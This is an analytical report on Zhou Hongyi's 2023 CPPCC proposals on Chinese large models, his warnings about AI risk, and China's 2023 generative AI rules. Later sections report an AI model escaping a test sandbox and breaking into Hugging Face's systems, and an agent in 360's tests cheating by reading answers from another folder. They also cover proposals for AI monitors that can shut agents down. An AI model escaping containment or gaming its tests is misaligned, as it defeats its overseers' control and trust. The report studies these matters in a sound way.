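# Zhou Hongyi's 2023 CPPCC proposals on Chinese generative AI and its security risks

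## What did Zhou Hongyi propose at the March 2023 Two Sessions?

Zhou Hongyi is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, which English-language reports often call Qihoo 360. He sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's highest advisory body. In March 2023, about three months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Zhou proposed that China develop its own "large models", the usual Chinese term for large neural networks such as the one behind ChatGPT. In interviews and posts around the same time, he warned that such systems could help hackers and might become self-aware, but he opposed pausing their development.

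Zhou's company, 360, provides digital security to government bodies, cities and companies. Zhou told Cui (2023), in *Foreign govt-backed hackers 'biggest threat' to cybersecurity*, that it had identified 51 hacker organisations that targeted China with the backing of foreign governments. China National Radio's site 央广网 reported in *扶持中小微成政府工作重点* (2023) that Zhou had been reappointed to the CPPCC and was starting his sixth year as a member. In the previous five-year term he had submitted 17 proposals on security issues. One of them, from 2022, dealt with intelligent connected vehicles, and Zhou told Cui that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology later announced that the field needed a security system. He gave no evidence in the article that the ministry acted because of him.

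### What a CPPCC proposal is

The Two Sessions are the yearly March meetings of China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and of the CPPCC's National Committee. In 2023 the CPPCC met from 4 to 11 March, according to Xinhua's *CPPCC National Committee briefs the media* (2023), and the NPC opened on 5 March. NPC deputies vote on laws, while the CPPCC is "strictly an advisory body", as iChongqing's *CPPCC members submit proposals* (2022) put it, and its members gain their seats by nomination. Under Article 3 of the CPPCC's charter (English text, 2018), they send comments and suggestions to Communist Party and state bodies through research reports, proposals and similar documents. Those bodies decide whether to act on them.

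A proposal (*ti'an*) is a formally submitted written suggestion, as distinct from a remark to the press. Individual members, groups of members, political parties and the CPPCC's special committees can all submit one. The CPPCC's Guizhou committee (政协贵州省委员会) gives the clearest account of what happens next in its *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), which cites the national rules as a basis. In Guizhou, a proposals committee screens each submission and can refuse one that lacks concrete suggestions, belongs to academic debate or promotes a particular product. It assigns the rest to the departments responsible for the matters they raise. The department must answer in writing by 31 October at the latest and explain any decision not to adopt the suggestion. A dissatisfied member can have the committee ask the department to reconsider.

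At the national level too, every proposal must receive a reply, whether or not the government adopts it, according to *99.9% handled* (2025) from the state broadcaster CGTN. The reply may be a plain refusal, and Pekingnology, a personal newsletter by a Xinhua employee, collected several in *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021). When CPPCC members asked the government to open assisted reproduction to single women, the National Health Commission restated its opposition at length. The securities regulator agreed with a proposal to tighten company law, but could only promise to cooperate with the legislature on the change.

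Official totals do not show what became of any single proposal, such as Zhou's. The CPPCC received 5,621 proposals in 2023, registered 4,791 and handled 99.9 percent of those registered, according to CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9 percent of 4,791 registered proposals in 2023* (2024), but handling a proposal does not mean adopting it. Figures from the State Council, China's cabinet, are more informative. Its departments dealt with 12,480 NPC suggestions and CPPCC proposals that year and drew on some 4,700 of them, a little under 40 percent, for more than 2,000 policy measures, according to Xinhua's *China's gov't departments handle 12,480 suggestions, proposals in 2023* (2024). This is the government's own count, and it can include suggestions that merely matched what officials already planned.

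### Three proposals and their subjects

The full text of Zhou's AI proposal does not appear to be public, so its content has to be drawn from interviews and press summaries. This is common. According to Pekingnology, there is no known central channel for publishing members' proposals, though some members release their own. The most detailed account is Peng Siyu's interview, *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新* (彭, 2023), which the *China Securities Journal* printed on 2 March, two days before the session opened.

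Zhou grouped three proposals under the slogan "up the mountain, down to the sea, help the small and micro". The mountain stood for advanced technology, especially the "chokepoint" technologies for which China depends on other countries. The sea stood for the "blue ocean" of business in digitalising industry, and "the small and micro" were small firms that risked falling behind.

- **Large models.** Zhou wanted large technology companies to develop them jointly with research institutions, and the state to support national open-source projects.
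- **Urban digital security.** Zhou told Peng that organisations within a city each built their own defences, and that many bought security hardware and software without the money to run it. He wanted cities to pool their data, experts, analysis and capabilities, so that city managers and regulators could see threats on one platform. Provinces, cities, counties and industrial parks would write "urban digital security service centres" into their development plans.
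- **Digital services for small firms.** These firms, in Zhou's words, had no money, no people and no technology, and could not copy the way large companies digitalise. He asked the government to cultivate software as a service, which a customer rents and uses through a browser or an app instead of installing and maintaining it.

For the second and third proposals, Zhou pointed to services that 360 already offered. The company later used the same three-part slogan for its own strategy, the news site Huanqiu reported.

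As reported, none of the three proposals concerned the security of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. The urban proposal was about protecting a city's networks and data from attack. CCTV+'s *CPPCC member proposes strengthening cybersecurity* (2023) carried an interview filmed on 22 February in which Zhou introduced the AI proposal as a way to promote the technology and added that China "must catch up with the tides". He warned that hackers could use ChatGPT in Cui's interview, but outside the part that described the proposal.

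Other members did raise such risks at the same session. Kou Gang, a professor at the Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, warned that large models could leak personal data and trade secrets or give out false information. He called for clearer legal limits and for platforms to monitor AI content, according to translations in *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Zhou formally raised the subject a year later, when his 2024 proposal asked for security standards and evaluations for large models, according to press coverage that 360 reposted in *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*.

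### The case for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI"

Zhou's argument for the AI proposal started from how ChatGPT came about. He expected AI to bring an industrial revolution and told Peng that China should study the mode of innovation behind the breakthrough as well as the technology. ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users within two months, which Zhou attributed to its being a good product that met a real need and that anyone could use.

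Zhou then attributed ChatGPT to a division of labour between OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. He said OpenAI concentrated on research, models and combining algorithms, while Microsoft contributed industrial and engineering strength and a focus on products. Without such a partner, a laboratory might produce good papers but not a product like ChatGPT. Chinese institutes and universities would therefore have to combine their research with engineering, product design and commercial sale. Feedback from users would then help improve the model.

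Zhou asked for a system of joint innovation between "large technology companies" and "key research institutions", which would give China its own "Microsoft + OpenAI" combination to lead the work on large models. He also asked the state to support several long-term open-source projects at national level, in which developers publish their work for others to use and change. He hoped that many contributors would build on a shared base. Shorter summaries agree on the substance, including *Entrepreneurs' proposals and suggestions for 2023 two sessions* (Ma, 2023), which reports the pairing, and *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* (Jiemian 界面新闻), which covers both recommendations. Their agreement is some reassurance without the text of the proposal, although all these reports probably originate with Zhou or his company.

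In Cui's interview, Zhou argued for openness because society would not get the full value of models like ChatGPT if they were only in the hands of a few corporations. He spoke of several research centres with access to open-source data, where researchers and innovative companies could contribute to a model and also pursue different paths of development. He thought China could match the ChatGPT of early 2023 within two to three years. He told China National Radio, more modestly, that China could reach a good position as a follower in the same period if state policy was encouraging.

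Zhou's account of OpenAI's success is plausible but oversimplified. OpenAI built and released ChatGPT itself, so the research company also had the product sense that Zhou credited to Microsoft. His explanation, as reported, also left out Microsoft's money. Another CPPCC member, the computer scientist Zhu Songchun, cited public reports that Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI by 2022 and would add $10 billion over the following years. Whoever played Microsoft's part in China would need funds on roughly that scale.

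His two recommendations are also in tension. The partnership he admired was a close commercial tie between two companies, and OpenAI had kept the model behind ChatGPT closed. Copying it faithfully would produce the concentration he objected to. Open-source projects might correct this if the paired companies had to publish their models, but in the published accounts Zhou attached no such condition.

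### What the proposal left open

As reported, the AI proposal describes how the work would be organised but gives few practical details. Zhou named no budget or lead ministry. He did not explain how the state would choose the companies and institutions, or who would own a model that a private company and a public university built together. It is unclear what "open source" would cover. The reports mention open-source projects and open-source data, but a project can publish its code and still withhold the trained model or the data. Nor did Zhou address computing power or the advanced chips that supply it, a surprising gap in a proposal he filed under "chokepoint" technologies. The unpublished text may contain more, though a newspaper interview of this length would probably have mentioned a budget or a plan for chips if the text had included one.

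ChinaTalk's *Top 10 NPC Delegate Proposals* labelled Zhou's idea "A Chinese NAIRR", after the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers shared computing power and data. The label overstates Zhou's proposal, which as reported lacks the shared computing, and fits Liu Qingfeng's better.

Liu heads iFlytek, a partly state-owned company known for voice recognition. He is an NPC deputy, so he submitted his ideas to the legislature as suggestions rather than to the CPPCC as proposals, though the two have much the same legal weight. *China Electronics News* (中国电子报, 2023) described his seven-part plan on 10 March. Like Zhou, Liu wanted companies to work with research institutions, but he specified that leading companies should play the central role, with national laboratories as partners and a dedicated national project to coordinate and support them. He asked the state to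 invest in public computing centres for universities, institutes and industry, and in a national platform for the basic data that large models need. He wanted Chinese hardware and software as the foundation. Other parts of the plan covered applications across industry and research into the jobs that AI might displace.

Liu also drew on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, but he was interested in their investment agreement rather than the division of tasks that Zhou had taken as a model. He suggested that Chinese industrial funds try similar terms so that founders and key engineers would have reason to stay with long-term work.

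Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, asked for far more from the state than Zhou did. He compared the influence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's, to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. In ChinaTalk's translation, he proposed that China raise AGI to the rank of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era state programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. National planners would create clusters of research, industry and investment funds under domestic control, covering the whole chain of development. Zhu said he wanted China to reach AGI first, whereas Zhou asked for a competent follower within three years, built mostly by companies like his own.

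## What security risks did he warn of, and why did he still oppose a pause?

Zhou discussed the dangers of generative AI in interviews and online between late February and the end of March 2023, but his proposals that year did not cover them. He described two kinds of danger, misuse, in which hackers use a chatbot to attack computer systems, and loss of control, in which the AI itself becomes the threat.

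### Hackers with a better tool

On 23 February 2023, *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reported remarks by Zhou published by the Chinese news site The Paper. Zhou said many hackers had already shown they could use ChatGPT to write attacks and phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. 360 was studying how to build a knowledge base to detect AI-generated attacks automatically.

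He sounded calmer on 6 March. He told Cui that hackers could use ChatGPT to search for code and obtain "cyberattack weapons", which would make their attacks more efficient. But he called it a "tool of assistance" that could not launch an attack by itself, so he thought defenders did not need to change how they fought cyberattacks. He said their priority was still to detect intrusions that victims notice only after a data leak, or never. To help with this, he wanted a national database of samples from attacks by foreign-backed hackers.

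Zhou's conclusion does not follow from his premise. A tool that only assists attackers can still change the defenders' work if it makes attacks much cheaper or more numerous. 360's research into AI-generated attacks suggests he expected some change. Perhaps he meant only that the aim of defence stayed the same.

Qi Xiangdong is president of Qi An Xin, a rival security company that began as part of 360. In remarks that ChinaTalk translated during the same session, he said AI could raise the skills of existing hackers and that "even ordinary people who don't understand code can become hackers". Zhou described the same attackers working faster, but Qi expected a larger shift, with more people becoming attackers. Qi's prediction gives defenders more reason to change their methods, because a method built around tracking a few dozen skilled groups will miss thousands of amateurs.

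Qi, however, preferred a "human + machine" defence to "defeating AI with AI", because he saw network security as a contest between people. He suggested training security models on large amounts of specialist data, using them to detect threats and find weaknesses in software, and educating more security staff. Zhou later adopted the "defeating AI with AI" approach.

### Forecasts of a conscious machine

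Zhou also made his first forecast about loss of control in February. According to Shi's report, he said ChatGPT was likely to develop a self-awareness that would threaten the human race within two to three years. He reasoned that a system with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, would gain capabilities its designers could not predict. He added that earlier AI had only matched keywords to existing answers, while ChatGPT answered flexibly, much as a person would.

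This reasoning has two gaps. A model can surprise its designers without being aware of itself, and a self-aware machine need not be hostile. Shi's report is an English summary of another outlet's article, so Zhou's original wording may have been more careful. In the same remarks, Zhou hoped that China would have world-leading chatbots of this kind in two to three years, which is about when, on his timetable, the technology would become a threat to humanity. He asked for full support for the work.

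Zhou returned to the subject on 30 March in a post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. According to Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause*, he cited an "exponential leap" in the technology and predicted that GPT-6 to GPT-8, future versions of OpenAI's model, would "develop consciousness, and even evolve into a new species". He also wrote that nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges AI would bring.

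### His reply to the pause letter

The Weibo post responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which researches technological risks to humanity. The signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) noted that they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

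News outlets reported different parts of Zhou's post. Jiang, writing for the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post*, reported his forecast of machine consciousness. Two state-run newspapers left it out and concentrated on his case for development. According to Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), Zhou wrote that it was "too early to worry about the risks" and that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry*, gave the same two points. The state-run coverage also included his expectation that people working with AI would become "Homo sapiens 2.0".

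Zhou did not set his case out formally, but the reports allow a reconstruction:

1. Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the risks.
2. Models of this kind would start an industrial revolution, raise productivity and so make the countries that had them more competitive.
3. A country without them would be insecure, and this was a greater danger than the technology itself.
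4. China should therefore continue to develop its own models.

The first step works only if the danger comes from a country's own models, but Zhou's examples suggest it can come from foreign ones. Hackers could turn ChatGPT, an American product, against Chinese targets, and a conscious GPT-6 would also be American. There is no reason to expect a new species to stay in the country that created it. China's lag made its models less dangerous for a while, but it also gave China less influence over the models that Zhou found most alarming.

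The lag also weakens any argument that the pause would hurt China. If Chinese companies needed two years to reach GPT-4, a six-month ban on training anything stronger would not have restricted them and would have given them time to catch up. Zhou himself wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China from developing its own models. So he objected more to the letter's message that people should slow down and worry than to any harm the pause would do to China.

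The second step in his argument was a common view in China. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars from Huaqiao University, argued that leadership in AI would affect the distribution of global power through productivity, technical standards and control of information. But the economic value of AI is a reason to have it eventually, and doesn't show that a six-month delay would do lasting damage. Zhou did not address the effects of such a delay in the published accounts.

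The third step changes the meaning of "security" from protection against harm by AI systems, which worried the signatories, to a country's strength relative to its rivals. Both concerns are reasonable, and a weak country may well be less able to protect itself from AI. But Zhou did not show that weakness is the *greatest* risk, because he did not compare it with the new species he predicted in the same post.

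Zhou's better objection was that AI's evolution was "no longer subject to individual will". If nobody can stop the technology, a voluntary pause achieves little. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar point in an interview quoted by Fortune, when he explained why he could not simply tell his engineers to stop: "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai thought a pause would need governments. The AI researcher Andrew Ng agreed that it was unrealistic without them, but he also thought government intervention would set a terrible precedent, according to Jiang. These objections are about whether a pause could work, so they are no reason to think the risk is small.

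Some Chinese experts supported the letter. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that a group from the mainland and Hong Kong considered the pace of progress "too fast". Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies AI ethics, signed it. He told 沈 (2023) that companies were all rushing into large models but few talked about how to prevent the risks, and that potential risks could become real within weeks. Zeng did not think six months would be long enough to deal with them, but he thought it was much better than no preparation. His argument answers the claim that it is "too early to worry", because work on safeguards has to start early if they take longer to build than dangers take to appear.

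### Can the warnings and the optimism both stand?

Zhou's warnings were arguably consistent with his opposition to a pause. His forecasts concerned future American models, while his reassurance was about Chinese ones that had not yet matched GPT-4. He also believed that the technology would advance whatever anyone wanted. If so, a country that builds large models will understand them better and have better tools to defend itself. A cybersecurity company has practical grounds for this view, since its staff study attack methods in order to stop them. Zhou also did not change his position between February and March, since he had asked for full support for development in the same remarks in which he predicted a threat to humanity.

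This defence justifies continuing to build models, but not the advice to put off worrying, because building more capable models does not by itself produce ways of controlling them. In February Zhou had given the world two to three years, and five weeks later he wrote that nobody knew how to handle the security problem. Given those views, one would expect a security specialist to ask for urgent research, whoever was building the models. According to reports, he did not ask for any in the proposals he took to the session.

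Zhou also may not have meant the forecasts very literally. Talk of a new species attracts attention, and alarm about AI helps a company that sells security. But he repeated the idea in his own post, so the press cannot have invented it.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

The period covered by Zhou's February 2023 forecast ended in February 2026. No AI system threatened the survival of the human race in that time. It is much harder to determine whether any became self-aware, and Zhou never named a test that would settle this. In *人工意识* (2025), an essay on artificial consciousness, the computer scientist Lin Zuoquan (林作铨) explained that consciousness usually means awareness of oneself and one's surroundings together with subjective experience, and that it remains an unsolved puzzle. He noted that in some surveys the public generally believed chatbots were conscious, while experts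 generally believed they were not.

Zhou has since given some evidence against his own forecast about AI self-awareness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation of its security skills. The model reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some people saw this as an AI "awakening" and others as a publicity stunt, according to *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), the introduction to a video interview with Zhou on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal. Five months after his deadline, Zhou said in 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026) that the model had not become self-aware. He said it had pursued its goal without malice, in a way nobody could predict.

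The forecast about GPT-6 to GPT-8 has no deadline and remains open. OpenAI has released GPT-6 models but not GPT-7 or GPT-8, and there is no accepted evidence that the GPT-6 models are conscious. The forecast is also very loose, because OpenAI decides what to call its models and "GPT-8" does not stand for any fixed level of ability.

Zhou's most sober statement has held up less well than either of his forecasts. He told Cui that ChatGPT could not launch cyberattacks by itself and that defenders could keep using their existing methods. This was a fair description of the chatbot in early 2023, but a model later carried out the Hugging Face intrusion while pursuing a test goal, with no hacker directing it at that target. Zhou abandoned the advice about defence within a year and a half of the interview.

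### From cages to security standards

In July 2023 Zhou told a conference in Beijing that large language models (LLMs) were still "unreliable", so government bodies and companies should "keep LLMs in a cage" when they first adopted them. Shen explains in *large language models should be 'kept in a cage' during initial adoption* that Zhou meant they should run the models separately from their existing business and use them as a "co-pilot" to assist people. A model built into complicated operations from the start could be hard to restrain. Zhou was warning about ordinary errors, and he no longer thought it too early to take precautions, at least for users.

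By 2024 he had also played down his original forecast. In an interview evidently from that year, which the broker uSMART reposted without a date, he called the chance that AI would enslave humanity "very small" for the time being and the prospect relatively remote. He said fear inspired by films such as *The Terminator* should not stop people from developing AI. He saw more immediate problems in data leaks, conventional cyberattacks and injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Zhou did not explain why he now considered the danger remote when he had once placed it two to three years away.

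Zhou proposed security standards and evaluations at the 2024 Two Sessions to keep people from misusing large models, according to China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024). He warned that criminals could use deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) for fraud, and that deepfakes could become a weapon against a country's political system. China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024) reported that he also wanted the government to encourage companies to strengthen both their security and their AI capabilities. 360 was already working in both fields.

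Competition with the United States remained central to Zhou's thinking. He said that leading in AI mattered to China's fate, and he pointed to OpenAI's work with the US Department of Defense. In 2023 this competition had been his reason to postpone worrying about security. A year later, in another interview in 360's compilation of his press coverage, he argued that China should take the security of large models seriously early so that it would not face restrictions in future international competition.

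His view of cyberdefence changed as well. In an interview published on 2 August, he told China Daily (2024) that traditional security was inadequate against AI-enhanced threats and that defenders needed AI of their own. This contradicts what he had told the same newspaper in March 2023.

### Tolerance for hallucinations

According to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), Zhou asked regulators at the 2025 Two Sessions to show moderate tolerance for hallucinations, the confident false answers that large models sometimes produce. He also asked them to let companies correct general mistakes. He hoped this would encourage more firms to repeat the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose model had impressed the industry.

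Zhou defended hallucination as part of what makes a model intelligent. He said in Global Times' *'Using AI to secure AI' in large language model applications* (2025) that the same ability to make unexpected connections could help researchers imagine new drug molecules or protein structures. Developers could reduce the errors by having a model check its answers against specialist databases and current online information. He acknowledged that false answers could be dangerous in policymaking, legal interpretation and business decisions.

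Leniency towards errors is compatible with the standards he had asked for in 2024, since an invented quotation and a deliberate cyberattack need different rules. Deciding which errors count as general is difficult because a false answer may be harmless in a conversation but serious in a court, and the reports of his proposal do not give a dividing line.

In the same interview Zhou was stricter about the systems that organisations build around a model. He warned that a model with access to internal documents might reveal them to the wrong person. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, could send harmful emails or halt a production line if attackers took control of it. He wanted policies to support leading companies that offered "security plus AI", a description that also fits his own company, 360.

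### Agents that get out of control

Zhou's 2026 proposals centred on AI agents. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) reported on 6 March that he called for public platforms to help small and medium-sized firms develop agents cheaply. He warned that "hacker agents" had turned cyberwarfare from a contest between people into an unequal one between people and machines, and he proposed using AI to govern AI. He asked the state to support companies skilled in both security and AI, which would build agents to deal with software vulnerabilities and trace attacks. He also asked it to deploy these agents in critical infrastructure and industrial networks.

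Lv and Zhu report in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* that Zhou made a further proposal on inference, the computing needed to run a model after its training. He asked for national coordination of this computing power, clusters near industrial centres and Chinese-made inference chips. Published accounts of his 2023 proposal had not mentioned chips or computing.

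His language grew stronger in June, after the American company Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and build attacks on its own. Zhou compared it to a nuclear weapon for cyberspace. He argued that for thirty years the balance between attackers and defenders had depended on vulnerabilities being hard to find, and that AI was removing that protection. The security industry's "old remedies" had failed and China needed its own Mythos, he said in a speech that 财经网 (2026) published as company publicity. The warning also served to promote 360's product, since the company launched what it presented as the Chinese equivalent at the same event. His reasoning about how hard vulnerabilities are to find is still sound, and it resembles what Qi had said about unskilled hackers three years earlier.

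At a forum in Tianjin on 2 September, Zhou called for ways for people to audit an agent, intervene in its work and block it (第一财经, 2026). These proposals are more specific than anything he had suggested about loss of control in 2023.

He gave his fullest account in October, in a long interview with the technology site TMTPost, *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026). He now considered loss of control certain and was unsure only how much harm it would do. He distinguished three causes: criminals could misuse an AI system, it could make a random error, or, most likely, an agent would pursue the goal people had given it by means they had not foreseen. During 360's own tests, Zhou said, an agent that found the answers in another folder on the disk would use them to cheat. He attributed this to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving a result. He argued that the moral rules developers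 add afterwards stop working when the goal is strong enough.

This account does not depend on the machine being conscious. Zhou said it was a mistake to believe that a machine without consciousness would not harm people. He still called large models a kind of "species", as he had in 2023, but now because their behaviour involves probability and chance in a way that ordinary software's does not. The new explanation is better because researchers can test whether an agent cheats or ignores a restriction, but have no agreed test for self-awareness.

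Zhou remained suspicious of calls to slow down. He said American companies were making them partly for publicity while speeding up their own work. He suspected that they wanted strict regulation to keep newcomers from catching up, much as nuclear powers promote non-proliferation, and tougher American sanctions to hold back Chinese open-source models. But he disagreed with people in China who dismissed the whole subject as an American trick, saying the danger was real even if the stories might be exaggerated.

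Zhou proposed using other AI systems to monitor agents and shut them down when necessary. He compared a pet mouse with a tiger: an escaped mouse is just lost, but an escaped tiger can kill its owner. The comparison implies that the danger grows with the power of the system. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for a limit on more powerful models for much the same reason. Zhou's plan depends on the monitoring systems improving at least as fast as the agents.

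## Did his proposals influence China's 2023 rules on generative AI?

Zhou's 2023 proposal probably had little effect on China's rules for generative AI, and no known document connects the two. The government issued the rules in July, four months after the Two Sessions. One article of the rules resembles his idea of pairing companies with research institutions, but many people were asking for such cooperation in 2023, and the article was not in the draft that the regulator published a month after the Two Sessions closed.

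### Rules before ChatGPT

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had already led the drafting of two sets of binding rules on algorithms and AI. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes both to official worries about online content. The earlier set covered algorithms that recommend content. News apps such as Toutiao had let algorithms choose what people read, which threatened the Communist Party's control over the news. The CAC published a draft in August 2021, and the rules took effect in March 2022.

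The other set dealt with "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. Officials were worried about deepfakes. The CAC and two ministries signed these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that CAC officials considered the deep synthesis rules insufficient, although they technically covered most generative AI. Labels can warn viewers about fake videos but do less to address the problems of chatbot text. The rules also left out offline services. Regulators and their advisers therefore quickly started on a new draft.

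The CPPCC session opened on 4 March 2023, when ministers were already discussing ChatGPT in public. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, gave reporters his view of it on 5 March, according to 科技日报's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023). The CAC published draft rules on generative AI (the Draft Measures) for comment on 11 April. It and six other agencies issued the final version (the Interim Measures) in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

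### What a provider has to do

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. This includes companies that let others connect to their model through a programming interface. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has an English text, which shows that most of the duties concern content and data:

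- **Content.** The provider carries the legal responsibility of a content producer for what its service generates. The output must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not, for example, incite subversion, promote ethnic hatred or endanger national security. The provider must also label generated images and video.
- **Training data.** The provider must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information.
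- **Users.** The provider must protect what users type in, handle their complaints and keep minors from becoming addicted. If users break the law with the service, it must act against them and report them.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. The quoted phrase roughly means services that could influence what many people think or lead them to act together.

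The filing goes to a registry that the CAC set up under the rules on recommendation algorithms. Developers describe how they trained and deployed an algorithm, including the datasets they used, and complete a security assessment report. The government then publishes a limited version of the filing. Sheehan noted in a 2023 paper that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, because each algorithm needed its own.

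### What changed between April and July

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the April draft and printed the Chinese beside it. The Chinese law firm Han Kun marked the changes in the final version in its comparison of the two texts (2023). The main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft Measures (April) | Interim Measures (July) |
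|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Art. 2: no explicit exclusion | Art. 2: excluded if the organisation does not offer the service to the public |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: output must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Art. 7: providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
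| Forbidden output | Art. 15: providers prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining the model or similar means | Art. 14: providers promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | Art. 6: all services to the public | Art. 17: only services that could affect public opinion or mobilise people |
| Real names | Art. 9: users must give their real identity | No such article |
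| Fines | Art. 20: up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | Art. 21: no amount given |
| Cooperation between companies and researchers | No such article | Art. 5: the state supports it |
| Shared data and computing | Art. 3: general support for basic technology | Art. 6: public platforms for training data, shared computing and more open public data |

The final version is more lenient than the draft, but some of the changes are smaller than they look. In the English translation, the draft covers the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering only people who develop or use such products *in order to* serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered laboratories that kept their models to themselves, and the final version only made this clear. The clarification still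 helped companies, which no longer had to worry about using a chatbot internally.

The change on accuracy mattered more. Nobody knew how to eliminate hallucinations from large models, so no provider could have guaranteed "true and accurate" output. Under the final text, providers must try to make output accurate but need not guarantee it. The text still bans "fake and harmful information", but an ordinary mistake does not automatically break the rules. The CAC had made some allowance for hallucinations two years before Zhou asked regulators to tolerate them.

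Dropping the three-month deadline also gave providers more time to retrain their models. But the final rules required them to act "promptly" against illegal content and report it to the authorities, which the draft had not. Removing the real-name rule may have made little difference, because the deep synthesis rules already required users to register under their real names.

In AGORA's English copy of Article 6, the state promotes the sharing of "algorithm resources", but the Chinese word, *suanli*, means computing power. The article is about sharing scarce computing power and does not require companies to share their algorithms.

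### The case for influence

Zhou made his proposal before the CAC published either version of the rules, so it could have influenced them. Article 5 supports cooperation between companies, universities and research institutions on generative AI, which resembles his plan for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI".

Zhou's proposal could plausibly have influenced the rules. The departments that received it could well have included the science ministry or the industry ministry. The CAC published the April draft alone, but both ministries joined it in issuing the July version, as did the state planning agency and the education ministry. If one of these bodies had Zhou's proposal, an official could have drawn on it when Article 5 was added.

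There is no evidence that this happened, though. The ministries had their own reasons to want a passage on cooperation, because promoting research and industry is part of their work.

Article 5 also resembles Zhou's proposal only loosely. Zhou wanted large technology companies and key institutions to lead the work in pairs. Article 5 covers industry associations, companies, schools, research institutions, cultural bodies and professional bodies, and gives none of them a leading role. It also includes cooperation on preventing risks, which was not part of his proposal as reported. His other main request, for national open-source projects, has no counterpart in the rules. Neither version mentions open source, and Article 6 calls for opening up "public data", which is different from releasing a model that anyone can modify.

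### Other people asked for the same things

Several others at the 2023 Two Sessions made suggestions at least as close to the final rules as Zhou's. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek, for example, asked for public computing and a national data platform, and both requests are closer to Article 6 than anything in Zhou's proposal.

Kou Gang, the professor who had warned of data leaks and false information, came closer still. According to the translations in ChinaTalk, he asked the government to:

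- revise internet laws and set "red lines" for generative AI;
- build platforms to monitor AI content;
- study how to protect intellectual property;
- connect the country's computing centres into one network, so that smaller companies and researchers could share them;
- open some government data to approved companies, institutions and universities;
- help universities, research institutions and companies innovate together.

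Kou's list covers both the restrictions and the support in the Interim Measures. He also warned that models might infringe copyright by patching together protected works, a problem that Article 7 addresses. Zhou's proposal, as reported, did not mention legal limits, content or copyright.

The rules match Kou's concerns much more closely than they match Zhou's proposals, but that similarity does not prove that Kou influenced them either. His concerns were common among people who followed the technology, and the CAC could have reached the same conclusions without him.

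Local governments had similar ideas. *平衡与发展* (2023), an analysis by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, notes that Beijing's city government published a plan in May 2023 to coordinate computing, open public data and encourage cooperation on large models. The ideas in Articles 5 and 6 of the Interim Measures were therefore already official policy in the capital when the Measures appeared.

Han Kun's lawyers credit public comments with the exclusion of research and internal use, and industry feedback with the softer requirements on data and accuracy. They do not name the commenters, and the firm had some reason to view the consultation favorably because it had published its own suggestions. But their explanation fits the timing, since these changes appeared after the CAC asked for comments. For the new support measures, they cite as background the American restrictions that made it hard for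 Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips.

### How Chinese AI rules get made

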